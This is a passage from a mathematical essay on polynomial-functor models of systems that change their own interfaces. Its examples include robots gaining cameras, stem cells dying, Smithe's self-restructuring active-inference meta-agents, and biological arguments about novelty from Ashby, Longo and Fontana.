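Spivak wires the three cells into an organ whose interface, here 2y^2, stays the same when a cell changes. The organ releases one substance and receives one signal from its surroundings. For each of the eight combinations of cell outputs, the wiring must choose the organ's output and decide what the nine receptors receive for each of the two outside signals. That gives 2 × 512² = 524,288 options per combination. Once a cell has become a neuron, only seven receptors remain, leaving 2 × 128² = 32,768 options. The old wiring assigned signals to two receptors that no longer exist, so the map of trees has to supply a new wiring.

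Spivak mentions that an interface can also divide. A tree could model this by replacing 2y^8 with 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 4y^64. Because the state set stays fixed, a cell with two internal states would become a pair of cells with only two states between them, unless the modeler had given the original cell enough states for both.

### Three ways for a cell to die

When a cell dies in Spivak's example, its interface becomes 0. The consequences below are derived from his definitions, but he does not state them.

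The polynomial 0 has no positions, and the tensor product multiplies positions, so 0 ⊗ p = 0 for every polynomial p. If one of the three cells dies, the combined interface is

0 ⊗ 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 0.

The two healthy cells lose all their outputs along with the dead one. A wiring from 0 into the organ still exists, but only because 0 has no positions to map, so the wiring produces no output for the organ.

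A further problem arises even before any cell has died. Spivak shows that a map from the constant tree on y to a tree p exists only if one can choose a position at the root and at every node that the inputs can then lead to. The system chooses its outputs but must be able to respond to every input. There is no such map to a stem cell's tree because, whatever the cell releases, a high signal at its third receptor leads to 0, which has no positions.

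Adding states would not help, because the definition of OrgTr requires a position for every state at every node, and 0 has no positions. Only a system with no states can run on a tree where every output can be followed by an input that leads to 0. This holds even for a cell that never receives the fatal signal, so wiring an organ to shield its cells from that signal would not allow them to run on the stem-cell tree.

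The reason is easiest to see in Spivak's treatment of chess. A map from the constant tree on y to the chess tree is a non-losing strategy for White, and 0 is the interface of a White player with no legal moves. If Black can force that outcome, no such map exists. To allow games that White loses, Spivak adds to every node a final position, "White loses", with no directions. A node that was 0 then becomes 1. The same change would let a cell run on its tree, although Spivak does not make it for cells.

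With death as 1, the dying cell shows one last output and can receive nothing more. The combined interface becomes

1 ⊗ 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 4y^0 = 4.

The two surviving cells can each show a last output, but then they halt too, as the robot did beside the closed coin jar. This suits a client logging out, which ends the conversation for both sides, but it is a poor model of one cell dying among others. It also conflicts with the organ's constant interface, because no map exists from 4, which has no directions, to 2y^2. The organ can keep its interface only if its wiring never delivers the fatal signal to any cell.

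The remaining option is to let the dead cell's interface become y at every later node, so that it receives only a tick, like the robot with its shutter down. The combined interface is

y ⊗ 2y^8 ⊗ 2y^8 = 4y^64,

which is exactly the interface of the two surviving cells. They carry on, and the organ can rewire itself around them.

| Interface of the dead cell | Combined interface of the three cells | Can a stem cell with states run on its tree? | Can the organ keep the interface 2y^2? |
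|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Only through an empty wiring with no output |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | Only if no fatal signal arrives |
| y | 4y^64 | Yes | Yes |

Three of Hyvernat's games between an Angel, who moves, and a Demon, who replies, correspond to 0, 1 and y. In "abort" (0) the Angel has no move, in "magic" (1) she has a move but the Demon has no reply, and in "skip" (y) each has exactly one option. If the cell plays the Angel, death as 0 means that the cell resigns, death as 1 means that its environment resigns, and death as y means that the game continues but nothing happens in it.

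An inert cell is still present, though, with interface y. At any single moment, a robot whose only option is to keep its shutter closed has the same interface. The cell is dead because its interface remains y along every branch of its tree. If all three cells die this way, their combined interface is y, but the organ still has the interface 2y^2. It continues to release a high or a low concentration, and the wiring alone determines which.

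## Can an agent choose changes to its own structure?

A polynomial tree specifies which interface follows each round of interaction, but it contains no goals or beliefs. When the robot outputs "fit" and the attempt succeeds, the tree moves to the two-camera interface whether the robot wanted a second camera or produced "fit" at random. In Spivak's stem cell example, the incoming signals alone determine what the cell becomes. A model of an agent that chooses its own structure also needs a mechanism that compares possible structures and picks one.

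*Structured Active Inference* (2024) proposes a model in which an agent can choose changes to its own structure. Its author is Toby St. Clere Smithe, who also gave the example of the hedgehog that rolls into a ball. Smithe begins by asking how to describe someone who gets on a bicycle or starts driving a car. Active inference, the theory he works in, has no standard answer because its usual models give an agent one fixed set of observations and actions.

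### From body shapes to bicycles

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how the world produces the agent's observations and responds to its actions. The agent revises its beliefs to fit its observations, and it acts to make its observations match the model's predictions. It uses the same measure of mismatch, called free energy, for both.

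The model's expectations therefore also serve as goals. *Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022) gives the example of a system that is nearly certain its temperature is in an acceptable range. When it senses a temperature outside that range, it moves somewhere else instead of giving up the belief. If it were completely certain, it would stop learning from its senses, and its actions would no longer depend on the actual temperature.

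In *Polynomial Life*, as in the hedgehog example, an interface lists the shapes a body can take, and the body acts by changing shape. It can also change shape by joining itself to something else, as when a person picks up chalk to work through a problem. The shapes can be abstract, as when someone enters a video conference. But the list is fixed, so it has to include holding chalk from the start. The 2024 proposal is meant for agents that replace the list.

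### A model and its controller

Smithe's agent has two parts. The first is a generative model on an interface p. It consists of a set of states S, a function that assigns a position to each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and each direction at that state's position. Smithe writes ϑ for the function and the probabilities together. The model is a system on p, except that the current state and direction determine only the probabilities of the next state.

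The model imitates the world, so its positions are observations the agent might make and its directions are actions the agent might take. In the robot's interface y^4 + y^2 + y, the positions are instead the robot's outputs, and the directions are the images it receives.

The second part, the controller, supplies the actions. It is a system on [p, y], the internal hom from p to the trivial interface y. Suppose the robot sees one of four images and can either turn or stay still, so that its generative model has the interface 4y^2. A map from 4y^2 to y picks one of the two actions for each of the four images, which makes 2^4 = 16 maps. A direction at any of these maps is one of the images, so

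[4y^2, y] = 16y^4.

The controller thus outputs a rule for responding to images and receives an image. Its states are probability distributions over S, which represent the agent's beliefs about the current state of the world. It updates those beliefs with each image, and its policy uses them to select an action. Together, the model and the controller form a closed system with interface y. The agent can run this system forward to predict the results of its actions before taking them.

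### Actions that change the agent

To describe agents that restructure themselves, Smithe collects the generative models on all interfaces into one category, ∫Gen. Its objects are triples (p, S, ϑ). A morphism from (p, S, ϑ) to (p′, S′, ϑ′) consists of a map of polynomials φ: p → p′ and a rule f that sends each old state to a new state, or to a probability distribution over new states. Updating with the old model and then applying f must give the same result as applying f and then updating with the new model.

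A "meta-agent" is an agent whose actions are these morphisms. Smithe suggests an interface such as

Σ_{(p, S, ϑ)} p(1) y^{Σ_{(p′, S′, ϑ′)} ∫Gen((p, S, ϑ), (p′, S′, ϑ′))}.

There is a position for each pair of a generative model and an observation possible on that model's interface. The directions at each position are all the morphisms from that position's model to any model, including itself. The meta-agent therefore observes which structure it has and what it perceives through that structure, and it acts by changing its structure.

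For a small version, take only two models. Model A has one camera and the interface 4y, and model B has two cameras and the interface 16y. Allow one change, from A to B, along with the option of leaving either model as it is. The formula then gives

4y^2 + 16y.

With one camera, the meta-agent can observe four images and has two actions, "keep" and "switch to B". With two cameras, it can observe sixteen pairs of images, and its only action is "keep".

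This interface contains no ordinary actions, so the robot can restructure itself but cannot turn or close its shutter. A modeler could add ordinary actions by multiplying each exponent by the number of them. The polynomial also does not guarantee that a change takes effect. A system on 4y^2 + 16y can respond to "switch to B" by staying with A. This usefully represents a failed attempt to fit the camera, but it means that something other than the choice has to carry out the change. In active inference, the generative process is the real source of an agent's observations and receives its actions, and it is distinct from the agent's model. The meta-agent sends its request for a new structure to that process, just as an ordinary agent sends a command to the outside world.

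Smithe writes that "one might imagine" such an agent seeking the structure that best explains its observations, but he offers no proof or simulation. The 2024 paper is an extended abstract on work in progress. Smithe promises a full paper soon, but his list of preprints does not include it. His earlier *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) also left systems of several interacting agents for later.

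The closest later work supplies parts of the proposal. *AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025) explains how to build a probabilistic model from smaller ones and obtain its inference procedure by composing the smaller models' procedures. That could help an agent that replaces one part of its model, but the paper's stated contributions concern building and optimizing models, not agents that restructure themselves. In *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer*, Libkind (2024) names a polynomial account of active inference as her main conceptual result from a workshop on category theory and active inference that she held with Spivak.

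### Sixteen pairs of images, four distinctions

Smithe's definitions imply, though he does not say so, that an agent cannot make full use of a new sensor while keeping its old state. The derivation is simplest in the robot's usual convention, where images are inputs. An open robot then has the interface y^4 with one camera and y^16 with two.

Changing the interface requires a map y^4 → y^16. Each side has only one position, so there is only one possible forward half of the map. The backward half sends each of the sixteen pairs of images to one of the four single images. There are 4^16 such functions, more than four billion, and each sorts the sixteen pairs into at most four classes.

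The new model could still have an update rule that treats all sixteen pairs differently, so the other half of the morphism matters too. Let s be a state of the old robot, and let e and e′ be two pairs that the map sends to the same single image x. Because f respects the updates,

update′(f(s), e) = f(update(s, x)) = update′(f(s), e′).

From the state the robot brought with it, the two pairs have the same effect. If f or the updates involve chance, the equation says that the probabilities of the next states are equal. The next state also comes from the old model through f, so the same argument applies to the next round. After two rounds, the robot can distinguish at most 4^2 = 16 of the 16^2 = 256 possible histories. The new model may contain states from which all sixteen pairs have different effects, but the robot never reaches them. A further change of structure would not raise this limit,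 because two successive morphisms compose into one, and the images still pass through the same four classes.

One obvious map keeps the old camera's image and discards the new camera's, so the robot would never use its second camera.

Losing a camera causes no such problem. A map y^16 → y^4 sends each single image to a pair, for instance by adding a dark image for the missing camera. The robot then acts as if its broken camera were pointing into the dark, which is plausible for a damaged system.

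The difference arises because maps of polynomials describe how to wire one system into another. A one-camera robot can stand in for a two-camera robot only by discarding information. In a polynomial tree, the step from one camera to two is a transition, and no function relates the new images to the old ones. Each node has its own rule for updating the state, so a robot with at least sixteen states can respond differently to each pair of images as soon as the second camera is working.

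In Smithe's own convention, directions are actions, so the same derivation applies to an agent that gains new ways to act. Suppose a pedestrian with four actions gets on a bicycle with sixteen. The map sends each cycling action to a walking action, perhaps pedaling to stepping and braking to stopping. This is a reasonable first guess for a beginner, but the carried-over model will keep predicting that each cycling action has the same effect as its walking counterpart, regardless of what happens on the road.

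In this convention, a second camera adds positions, so the interface grows from 4y to 16y. The map assigns one pair of images to each of the four old images. Smithe requires f to respect updates but does not say that it must preserve positions, as maps between coalgebras normally do. If f must preserve positions, the carried-over model can predict at most four of the sixteen pairs. Otherwise, the model can predict other pairs too, but the map between the interfaces no longer constrains what the agent expects to see.

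The triple (p, S, ϑ) also leaves out the controller, and a map p → p′ only converts controllers for p′ into controllers for p. It would turn a cyclist's controller into one for a pedestrian, for example, but not the reverse. But according to Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, the generative model alone determines how an active inference agent infers and acts. An agent with a new model can therefore work out a new controller from it.

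### Better models need new beliefs

A similar limit applies when the interface stays the same. Suppose the robot has no choice of action and watches a lamp that alternates between lit and dark. Its generative model has the interface 2y and two states, "lit" and "dark", each followed by either state with probability one half. The robot then adds two more states to its model, also "lit" and "dark", that always alternate. The rule f sends each old state to itself.

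After a first observation of "lit", the old model assigns the next nine alternating observations a probability of (1/2)^9 = 1/512. The expanded model assigns the same probability, because the carried-over belief puts no weight on the new states. If the robot also moves half its belief to the new "lit" state, the probability rises to 1/2 + 1/1024.

The improvement comes from the shift in belief, which is not part of the morphism. More generally, if f preserves positions, a new model that starts from the carried-over belief assigns every sequence of observations the same probability as the old model. Smithe counts model expansion among the changes a meta-agent could make, but on this reading expansion alone never improves the agent's explanation of its observations.

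A modeler could add shifts of belief as separate actions. The robot could then move to a larger model in which all sixteen pairs of images matter and give some weight to the states that distinguish them. Smithe also defines a version of his models with initial beliefs, in which the new beliefs must be the old ones carried across by the morphism. The meta-agent's formula uses the version without initial beliefs, so it allows a shift but does not specify how the agent should make one.

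### Who restructures the meta-agent?

The small meta-agent can replace a one-camera model with a two-camera model, but it cannot change the interface through which it makes that choice, 4y^2 + 16y. If a third camera becomes available, the meta-agent has no position for a three-camera model and no action that leads to one.

A second level can supply them. With three cameras there are 4^3 = 64 combinations of images, and a meta-agent that can move from one camera to two or three, and from two to three, has the interface

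4y^3 + 16y^2 + 64y.

A second-level agent could choose between this interface and the old one. If it can keep either or upgrade from the old to the new, its own interface is 20y^2 + 84y, since the old and new meta-agents have 20 and 84 positions respectively. This second-level interface is itself fixed, as the lower one was before the second level was added.

The limit on new directions also applies to the upgrade. The natural map from the old meta-agent's interface to the new one sends each two-camera position to the matching two-camera position. The new position has two directions, "keep" and "add a third camera", but the old one had only "keep", so the map has to send both back to "keep". The carried-over model therefore predicts that adding a third camera will change nothing, and an agent with that model would have no reason to add one.

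Adding levels only moves the problem to the top, because the top interface in any finite tower never changes. A finite meta-agent also can't put its own interface on its list, because its number of positions would then have to equal that same number plus the positions of every other entry. An interface meant to range over all interfaces faces a more general size limit. An infinite tower has no top, but the modeler must specify all of it.

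An agent can make choices despite this regress. The meta-agent can decide to fit a second camera even though no one chose the meta-agent's own interface, just as people make decisions without having chosen how their brains make them. But because of the regress, a meta-agent cannot choose changes to every part of itself. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe encountered a related difficulty with autopoiesis, the process by which a living system maintains itself. Such a system would need a goal like "maintain my morphology", which he notes "appears self-referential", and he left open how to encode it. He mentions that the system could avoid an undesirable configuration that represents its dissolution. This would replace the self-reference with a position on a list, much as the meta-agent's formula does.

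### A fixed top level may be enough

Most agents that learn new structures may never need to change the level at which they choose. Da Costa and colleagues describe structure learning as working out which hidden variables exist, how they affect one another, how strong those effects are and what state each variable is in. An agent infers states quickly, strengths more slowly and structures slowest, because each needs more data than the last. In some worlds the agent can also change the structure by acting, for example by removing an object from a game.

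One of the search methods they discuss closely resembles a small meta-agent. It uses a policy whose states are models and whose actions add or remove parts of a model. The policy moves among many structures, but its set of permitted edits stays the same. Unlike the morphisms in ∫Gen, these edits don't have to preserve the old model's updates, so one edit can change what the agent predicts.

Da Costa and colleagues point to working systems that learn structures in this broad sense. One, AXIOM, masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of interaction. Another learned simplified Atari games about as efficiently as people do. It searches through all programs up to a certain length in a fixed programming language, which can express far more structures than anyone could list by hand. These results support the claim that an agent can learn a great deal with a fixed top level, though neither was a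 test of Smithe's formula.

Structure learning can account even for the bicycle without a change of interface. Da Costa and colleagues explain that active inference usually draws the boundary around an agent's brain and treats the body as part of the outside world. On that view, a person who gets on a bicycle keeps the same nerves, with the same possible signals, but the world responds to those signals differently, so the rider has to learn a new model of it.

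A modeler could also draw the robot's boundary around its circuit board. If both cameras send their images through a cable that could already carry sixteen different signals, fitting the second camera leaves the board's interface unchanged, and the robot only has to learn what the unfamiliar signals mean. If the old cable could carry only four signals and the second camera needs its own connector, the board's interface has to grow, and the robot cannot recover the missing images by learning from the old connector alone.

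## Is replacing an interface more than switching modes within a larger one?

When the robot fits its second camera, its polynomial tree replaces y^4 + y^2 + y with y^16 + 2y^4 + y. A skeptic can instead say that the robot always had one larger interface and used only some of its positions until it fitted the camera. Fitting the camera is then a change of mode, like opening the shutter. This description gets the robot's behavior right, but it causes problems when the robot has to be connected to other systems.

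### Adding up the interfaces

Call the one-camera interface p and the two-camera interface q. Their sum is

p + q = y^16 + 3y^4 + y^2 + 2y.

It has seven positions, three for the robot with one camera and four for the robot with two. "Shut with one camera" and "shut with two" are separate positions, although the robot receives only a tick in each.

Suppose the robot has two internal states at every node of its tree. The skeptic gives it four by pairing each state with a record that reads "one camera" or "two cameras". The record determines which half of the sum p + q the robot's position comes from. A successful fitting changes the record from "one camera" to "two cameras", and nothing changes it back. The resulting system has the fixed interface p + q and produces the same outputs as the robot on the tree for every sequence of inputs.

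The same construction works for any tree. Let P be the sum of all the interfaces in the universe. A position of P is an interface together with one of its positions. If all sizes are finite, each position of P is a list of numbers with one entry marked, and the marked entry is the number of directions at that position. The list [4, 2, 1] with the 4 marked represents the one-camera robot with its shutter open.

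The skeptic turns a system on a tree into a system on P by pairing each state with the node that the interaction has reached. The pair determines an interface and a position, and each input leads to a next state and a next node. Since the node is now part of the state, a single function S → P(S) covers the whole run, even if the original rule differed from node to node. Spivak does not form the sum P, but the construction follows from his definitions, as do the calculations below unless a source is named.

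The skeptic can also argue that, in one sense, no change of interface ever produces a behavior that was not already there. The terminal coalgebra of P is a set of trees, and each tree is a complete plan that specifies an interface and an output now and after every possible sequence of inputs. Each state of each system on P unfolds into exactly one tree. The set therefore already contains the plan for a robot that fits a camera at its first attempt, the plan for one that succeeds only at its thousandth, and every other plan that the universe allows.

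But membership in this set means very little. Niu and Spivak point out that even the polynomial 2y, with two positions and one direction at each, has uncountably many trees. A language like English can single out only countably many of them, so most have no description. The terminal coalgebra contains the robot's future only because it contains every possible future, so membership doesn't help identify which one will occur.

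### Commitment and repeated choice

A system on p + q can do much that the robot's tree rules out. For each of the robot's four states, a designer has

4^16 + 3 × 4^4 + 4^2 + 2 × 4 = 4,294,968,088

options. For a state with one camera, only 22 of these follow the tree. Many of the others describe robots that gain a camera by blinking or lose one when light comes from the left. Two robots on p + q could even have identical records of outputs and inputs and then continue with different numbers of cameras, because the hidden state can decide. In a polynomial tree, the record alone determines the next interface.

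The interface p + q also does not show Spivak's distinction between the sum of two constant trees, where the first choice is final, and the constant tree on the sum, where the choice is offered again every round. The robot's tree differs from both because it starts with p and can move to q once. Over ten rounds, the sum of constant trees allows 2 possible sequences of interfaces, the robot's tree allows 10, and the constant tree on the sum allows 1,024.

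| Tree | Which interface is active | Possible sequences over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the constant trees on p and q | The first output decides for good | 2 |
| The robot's tree | p until a fitting succeeds, then q for good | 10 |
| Constant tree on p + q | Each output decides again | 1,024 |

The skeptic assigns the interface p + q to all three. They then differ only in a regularity in how their states happen to change, which can't be determined from the interface. But an engineer who connects something to the robot needs to know whether a second camera will stay once it is fitted.

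### Connections for situations that never arise

Suppose two robots share a workshop with a single spare camera, so at most one robot can have two cameras. In the tree version, the wiring between the robots and the workshop determines which attempt to get the spare succeeds. This wiring must cover 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of positions at the start, and 4 × 3 = 12 once one robot has the spare. It never has to cover the case where both robots have two cameras, because a map of trees supplies further wirings only for the branches that its earlier wirings can reach.

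On the skeptic's account, each robot always has the interface p + q, so the pair has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and every wiring must be defined at all of them. In sixteen of these positions both robots have two cameras, and one of those sixteen has 256 directions. Here the modeler can fill in the impossible cases arbitrarily, which adds work but causes no other problem.

Sometimes no filling exists. Take one of Spivak's stem cells, with two concentration levels, and let death turn its interface into 1. The cell can be a stem cell, a neuron or dead, so its summed interface is

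2y^8 + 2y^2 + 1.

In the tree version, the cell can be wired into an organ with the interface 2y^2 as long as the wiring never sends the fatal signal, because nothing then reaches the dead cell's branch. With the summed interface, the wiring must also map the organ's two possible signals to inputs of the dead cell. The dead cell has no inputs, so no such map exists, even though the cell never dies.

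The full sum P has the same defect in an extreme form. It includes every position with no directions, such as the coin jar with its slot closed, so there is no map from P to the trivial interface y. The controllers of Smithe's agents output such maps, so an agent whose model had the interface P could not have a controller.

The skeptic could drop the positions with no directions, or keep only the interfaces that the system will reach. But which interfaces it reaches depends on the wiring, so the modeler has to work through the tree before simplifying it. It is safer to wire the parts together as trees and convert only the finished whole into a system on a fixed interface. The objection therefore holds for complete systems but can fail for their components.

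Another repair is to keep the large interface and attach the missing rules to it. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (Aberlé, 2026) does something similar for computer programs. A position is a call to a function, and a direction is the result. A specification adds a condition that each call must meet and another that its result must then meet. Aberlé proves that if every part of a program meets its specification, the program assembled from those parts does too. A specification for p + q could likewise require that a robot with two cameras never return to one. However, each of Aberlé's conditions concerns a single call and its result, so to state a rule about the order of rounds, the skeptic would have to make each call carry a record of earlier ones, which would rebuild the tree inside the specification.

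### An interface too large for its own list

If sizes must be finite, the universe contains the interfaces y, 2y, 3y and so on. P includes the positions of all of them, so it has infinitely many positions, and no finite list of numbers encodes it. P, which was supposed to include every other interface, is therefore not one of the interfaces in the universe.

Allowing infinite sizes doesn't help. Suppose the number of positions of P were some size κ in the universe. If the universe contains the size 2, it also contains 2^κ, because products of its sizes stay inside it. Some interface in the universe then has 2^κ positions, and P includes all of them. But Georg Cantor proved that 2^κ is always larger than κ, so P has more than κ positions, which contradicts the assumption. A modeler can move to a larger universe in which P is an ordinary interface, but that universe has its own larger sum,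 which also lies outside it.

Aberlé wrote the whole theory in Agda, a programming language and proof checker that enforces this limit by sorting types into levels. Positions and directions come from the lowest level, called Set, while the collection of all polynomials belongs to the next level, Set₁. Since a sum of polynomials needs an index from Set, Agda would not accept the sum of all polynomials as a polynomial of the same kind. Niu and Spivak say they will "mostly ignore size issues", which is reasonable in a textbook that considers one interface at a time.

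The interface of Smithe's meta-agent has the same problem, because its formula ranges over every generative model and Smithe does not bound the models' state sets. Any set can be the state set of a model on y that never changes state, so there are at least as many models as sets, and no set can index them all. As written, the formula therefore does not define a polynomial on sets. It does if a modeler restricts the interfaces and state sets to a universe, but the meta-agent's own interface then lies outside that universe.

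This is hardly a problem for the skeptic in the robot's case, because p + q has seven positions and is itself a finite interface. It matters when growth has no limit. For example, a cluster might start as one stem cell and gain another in every round. With n cells its interface is 2^n y^{8^n}, which is finite for every n. A polynomial tree over the finite universe can describe the cluster, and even a system with a single state can run on it. No fixed finite interface is large enough, because the cluster's inputs eventually outnumber those the interface provides. The skeptic therefore needs an infinite interface, and also infinitely many states to count the cells.

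So within the finite universe, replacing interfaces can do something that switching modes cannot. The skeptic can fairly answer that mathematicians use infinite sets all the time, but an infinite interface is a strange description of something that has finitely many inputs and outputs at every moment.

### Fixed rules and changing programs

The skeptic's argument predates polynomial trees. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby denied that a machine or an organism could change its own organization by itself. By organization he meant the rule that takes a system's present state to its next one. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the reasoning. If the rule seems to depend on the current state, the real rule is a larger one that never changes. If the rule depends on an outside input, the system is not changing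 itself. If the source of that input counts as part of the system, the larger rule is again fixed.

Ashby's own homeostat illustrates his point. When its few essential variables leave their safe range, an upper level of the machine resets the lower level's connections at random. This reorganizes the lower level, but the machine as a whole follows the same rule throughout. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes a passage in which Ashby says that a machine can appear self-organizing only if it is coupled to something else. The robot fits this description well, since it gains a camera only if the workshop sends back "success", and the robot and workshop together follow a rule that never changes.

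The notebook page accepts the logic but questions whether this is what most people mean by self-organization. The doubt is reasonable because the argument applies to everything that obeys fixed laws. If the laws of physics do not change, then by Ashby's standard a person who learns to read has not changed their own organization.

A universal Turing machine makes the difficulty precise. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal one reads a description of another machine from its tape and imitates that machine. In the usual design, the imitated machine cannot access its own description, but a universal machine can easily be designed to allow this, and ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. If the imitated machine overwrites part of its description, it behaves differently from then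 on, although the universal machine's table of rules stays the same.

The interface between the machine and its tape does not change either. In an exercise by Niu and Spivak, each cell of the tape holds one of three symbols. The tape outputs the symbol in the current cell and receives a symbol to write and a move left or right, so its interface is 3y^6, with three positions and six directions at each. Programs of any length can replace one another in the machine without changing this interface.

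Self-modification can therefore be real even if it is reducible to fixed rules. The reduction shows that the modification happens at one level of description and not at another. A programmer who wants to know what the computer will do next has to look at the program, because the table of rules is compatible with every program. In the same way, p + q is compatible with robots that gain a camera, lose one, or alternate between having one and not having one.

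The comparison can also make self-modification too broad a category. If any change in a stored record counts, then opening or closing the shutter does too, because the robot's state records whether it is open. A program differs from other records in that it governs how the machine responds to everything that comes later. The record "two cameras" does this to some extent, since it determines which outputs the robot can produce and which inputs it can receive for the rest of the run, while an open shutter affects only the current round.

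A second difference, which counts against the robot, is that the modeler chose both possible values of its record. A universal machine can run programs its designer never thought of, because it has a general method for interpreting descriptions.

A polynomial tree can also have such a method. Over the finite universe, suppose the robot starts with the interface 3y, whose three positions are "new entry", "add one" and "done". With these it can spell out any list of numbers. After "done", the tree moves to the interface that the list encodes, plus one extra position, "rewrite", that leads back to 3y. To specify q, which is [16, 4, 4, 1], the robot outputs "new entry" four times, "add one" twenty-five times and "done" once, which takes thirty rounds. A few lines of rules thus give the robot access to every finite interface, including ones the modeler never considered individually. No finite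 interface can replace this tree, for the same reason as with the growing cluster.

This robot comes much closer to a program that rewrites itself than does a robot that waits for a camera its modeler has already planned. But the model doesn't explain how a finished list becomes a working interface. Spelling out [16, 4, 4, 1] gives the robot sixteen inputs because the modeler made that the rule. A physical robot would still have to find a camera and connect it.

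## Does it matter that all possible interfaces are fixed in advance?

The robot that spells out its own interface can reach every finite polynomial, but only because its modeler chose finite polynomials as the options beforehand. Some theoretical biologists think any such choice excludes the most important kind of self-modification. Applied to polynomial trees, their argument has two premises. The first is that when living systems remake themselves, they create possibilities nobody could have listed beforehand. The second is that a polynomial tree lists, before the first round, every interface its system can ever have. If both are true, polynomial trees miss something that living systems do.

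### Lungs, swim bladders and worms

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) give the fullest defense of the premise about living systems in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. They start from phase space, the set of all states that a physical theory allows. A planet's phase space, for example, contains every combination of position and momentum it could have. Physicists define this space first and then use equations to find a path through it. Longo and colleagues argue that in evolution the space itself keeps changing, and that nobody can state beforehand what it will contain.

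Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover at one depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, and natural selection turned the resulting sac of air and water into an organ for controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm could evolve to live only inside them. The swim bladder would make such a worm possible without causing it to evolve, a relation they call enablement. They argue that no one could list every new use that human body parts might acquire over the next three million years, because we can't name all the environments in which selection might act, and we couldn't tell whether our list was complete.

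Longo and colleagues conclude that the uses of a body part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no algorithm can list them. Only "indefinite" supports this conclusion. No known rule determines what counts as a use, so an algorithm would have no defined set to list. They support this claim with examples rather than a proof. By "unorderable" they mean that evolution branches and that organs on different branches are not comparable, but this does not prevent listing. A genealogist can list everyone in a family tree, generation by generation, even though cousins are neither ancestors nor descendants of each other. The same method lists the nodes of the robot's polynomial tree.

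They also deny that every change in a phase space is a novelty of this kind. In statistical mechanics, the number of particles n can vary, and the number of dimensions, 6n, varies with it. This causes little trouble because physicists already know everything an extra particle could do, so they only need to add the number of particles as another parameter.

By this standard, the robot's second camera is not a real novelty, and neither are the new cells in a growing cluster. Longo and colleagues discuss a river that shapes its own banks. Its course is hard to calculate, but the calculation involves only quantities physicists knew from the start. A system can therefore modify its own boundary even when every possibility could have been stated in advance, so the objection applies only to some boundary changes.

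### Objects that change other objects

In *The barrier of objects*, Fontana and Buss (1996) had earlier traced a similar problem to the form of the equations. The variables of a dynamical system hold numbers that describe objects, not the objects themselves. The equations for the moon's orbit, for example, represent the moon only by numbers for its position and momentum. This works because the moon stays the same while it moves, but molecules react according to their structure, and their reactions produce molecules with other structures. According to *The limits of dynamical systems*, a short text on Fontana's website, the strength of the interactions in such equations may vary, but the interacting entities cannot change from within. The modeler has to choose the entities first, so the equations cannot explain where those entities came from. Fontana and Buss call this the existence problem.

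They illustrate it with a chain of biological novelties. A mutation produces a new gene sequence, which produces a new protein. The protein triggers new reactions, which extend a metabolic pathway so that the cell can use a new resource. A simple rule generates all possible sequences, although there are about 10^120 sequences of 200 positions with four symbols. For new resources, biologists don't know what kind of space to search, because what counts as a resource depends on how one metabolic network connects to others.

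Fontana and Buss represent molecules as expressions of the λ-calculus, a formal language in which every expression can act as a function and take any other expression as input. Their simulated reactor holds 1,000 or 2,000 expressions. In each collision, two random expressions meet, one takes the other as input, and the result replaces a random expression in the mixture. After many collisions, the mixture often settles into a set of expressions that keep producing one another.

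A simpler example than theirs shows how this can create new objects. Let K be the function that turns any input x into a function that always outputs x. Applying K to itself gives K₁, which always outputs K. Applying K to K₁ gives K₂, which always outputs K₁, and so on. If we write K₀ for K, then in every collision K₀ turns Kₙ into Kₙ₊₁, and any other Kₙ turns its input into Kₙ₋₁. Collisions can therefore produce infinitely many different expressions from copies of K alone.

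But the set of all λ-expressions is also fixed. A short grammar generates them, and anyone could list them by length. Fontana and Buss imagine an infinite reactor that could hold every fully simplified expression. Their model adds no possibilities outside that set, but it does give a reason for each change. K₁ appears because of what K does to its input, whereas y^16 appears after "fit, success" in the robot's polynomial tree only because the modeler put it there.

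The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, an older influence on this debate, argued that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". This means that whatever carries out an organism's transformations, such as its enzymes, is itself a product of the organism, though matter and energy still come from outside. In his (M,R)-systems, metabolism, repair and replication produce one another in a circle. Fontana and Buss share his interest in this circle but object that his components are pure functions, with no account of how one object constructs another. Rosen also claimed that nobody could formalize such systems. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) expressed closure to efficient causation in the λ-calculus to challenge the related claim that these systems are not computable.

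Longo co-wrote both that paper and the paper on evolution, and the two are consistent. Longo and colleagues compare metabolic cycles to recursive definitions, which are circular but cause no mathematical problem. Evolution is harder because the modeler doesn't know which quantities to include. Self-production and novelty that can't be listed in advance are thus separate problems, and a model could handle one without the other.

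### Updating, restructuring and reconstruction

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, state more exactly what a fixed list would leave out. They describe an organism at each moment with a probabilistic model. It has a repertoire of variables with their possible values, a graph of which variables depend on which, and probabilities for those dependencies. This lets them distinguish three kinds of change:

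- *Updating* changes the probabilities and leaves everything else alone.
- *Restructuring* also changes the graph but keeps the same variables.
- *Reconstruction* changes the repertoire itself, for example by adding a measurement channel, a means of acting or a new variable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson treat updating and restructuring in a standard mathematical way, but acknowledge that they have no complete mathematics of reconstruction. They want an account of how a system can transform its own variables "without being reduced to a predefined transition system".

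*Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of restructuring. In a game of tag, one player's influence on another is "chasing", "escaping" or absent. With two players, a 2 × 2 table records every influence, including each player's influence on themselves, so there are 3^4 = 81 possible tables. A finite-state machine moves among these tables as the players change roles, but it has no state for a third player or another type of influence.

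The polynomial models can be sorted in the same way, if a "model" means an interface together with its current wiring.

| Example | Mechanism | Kind of change | What the modeler fixes |
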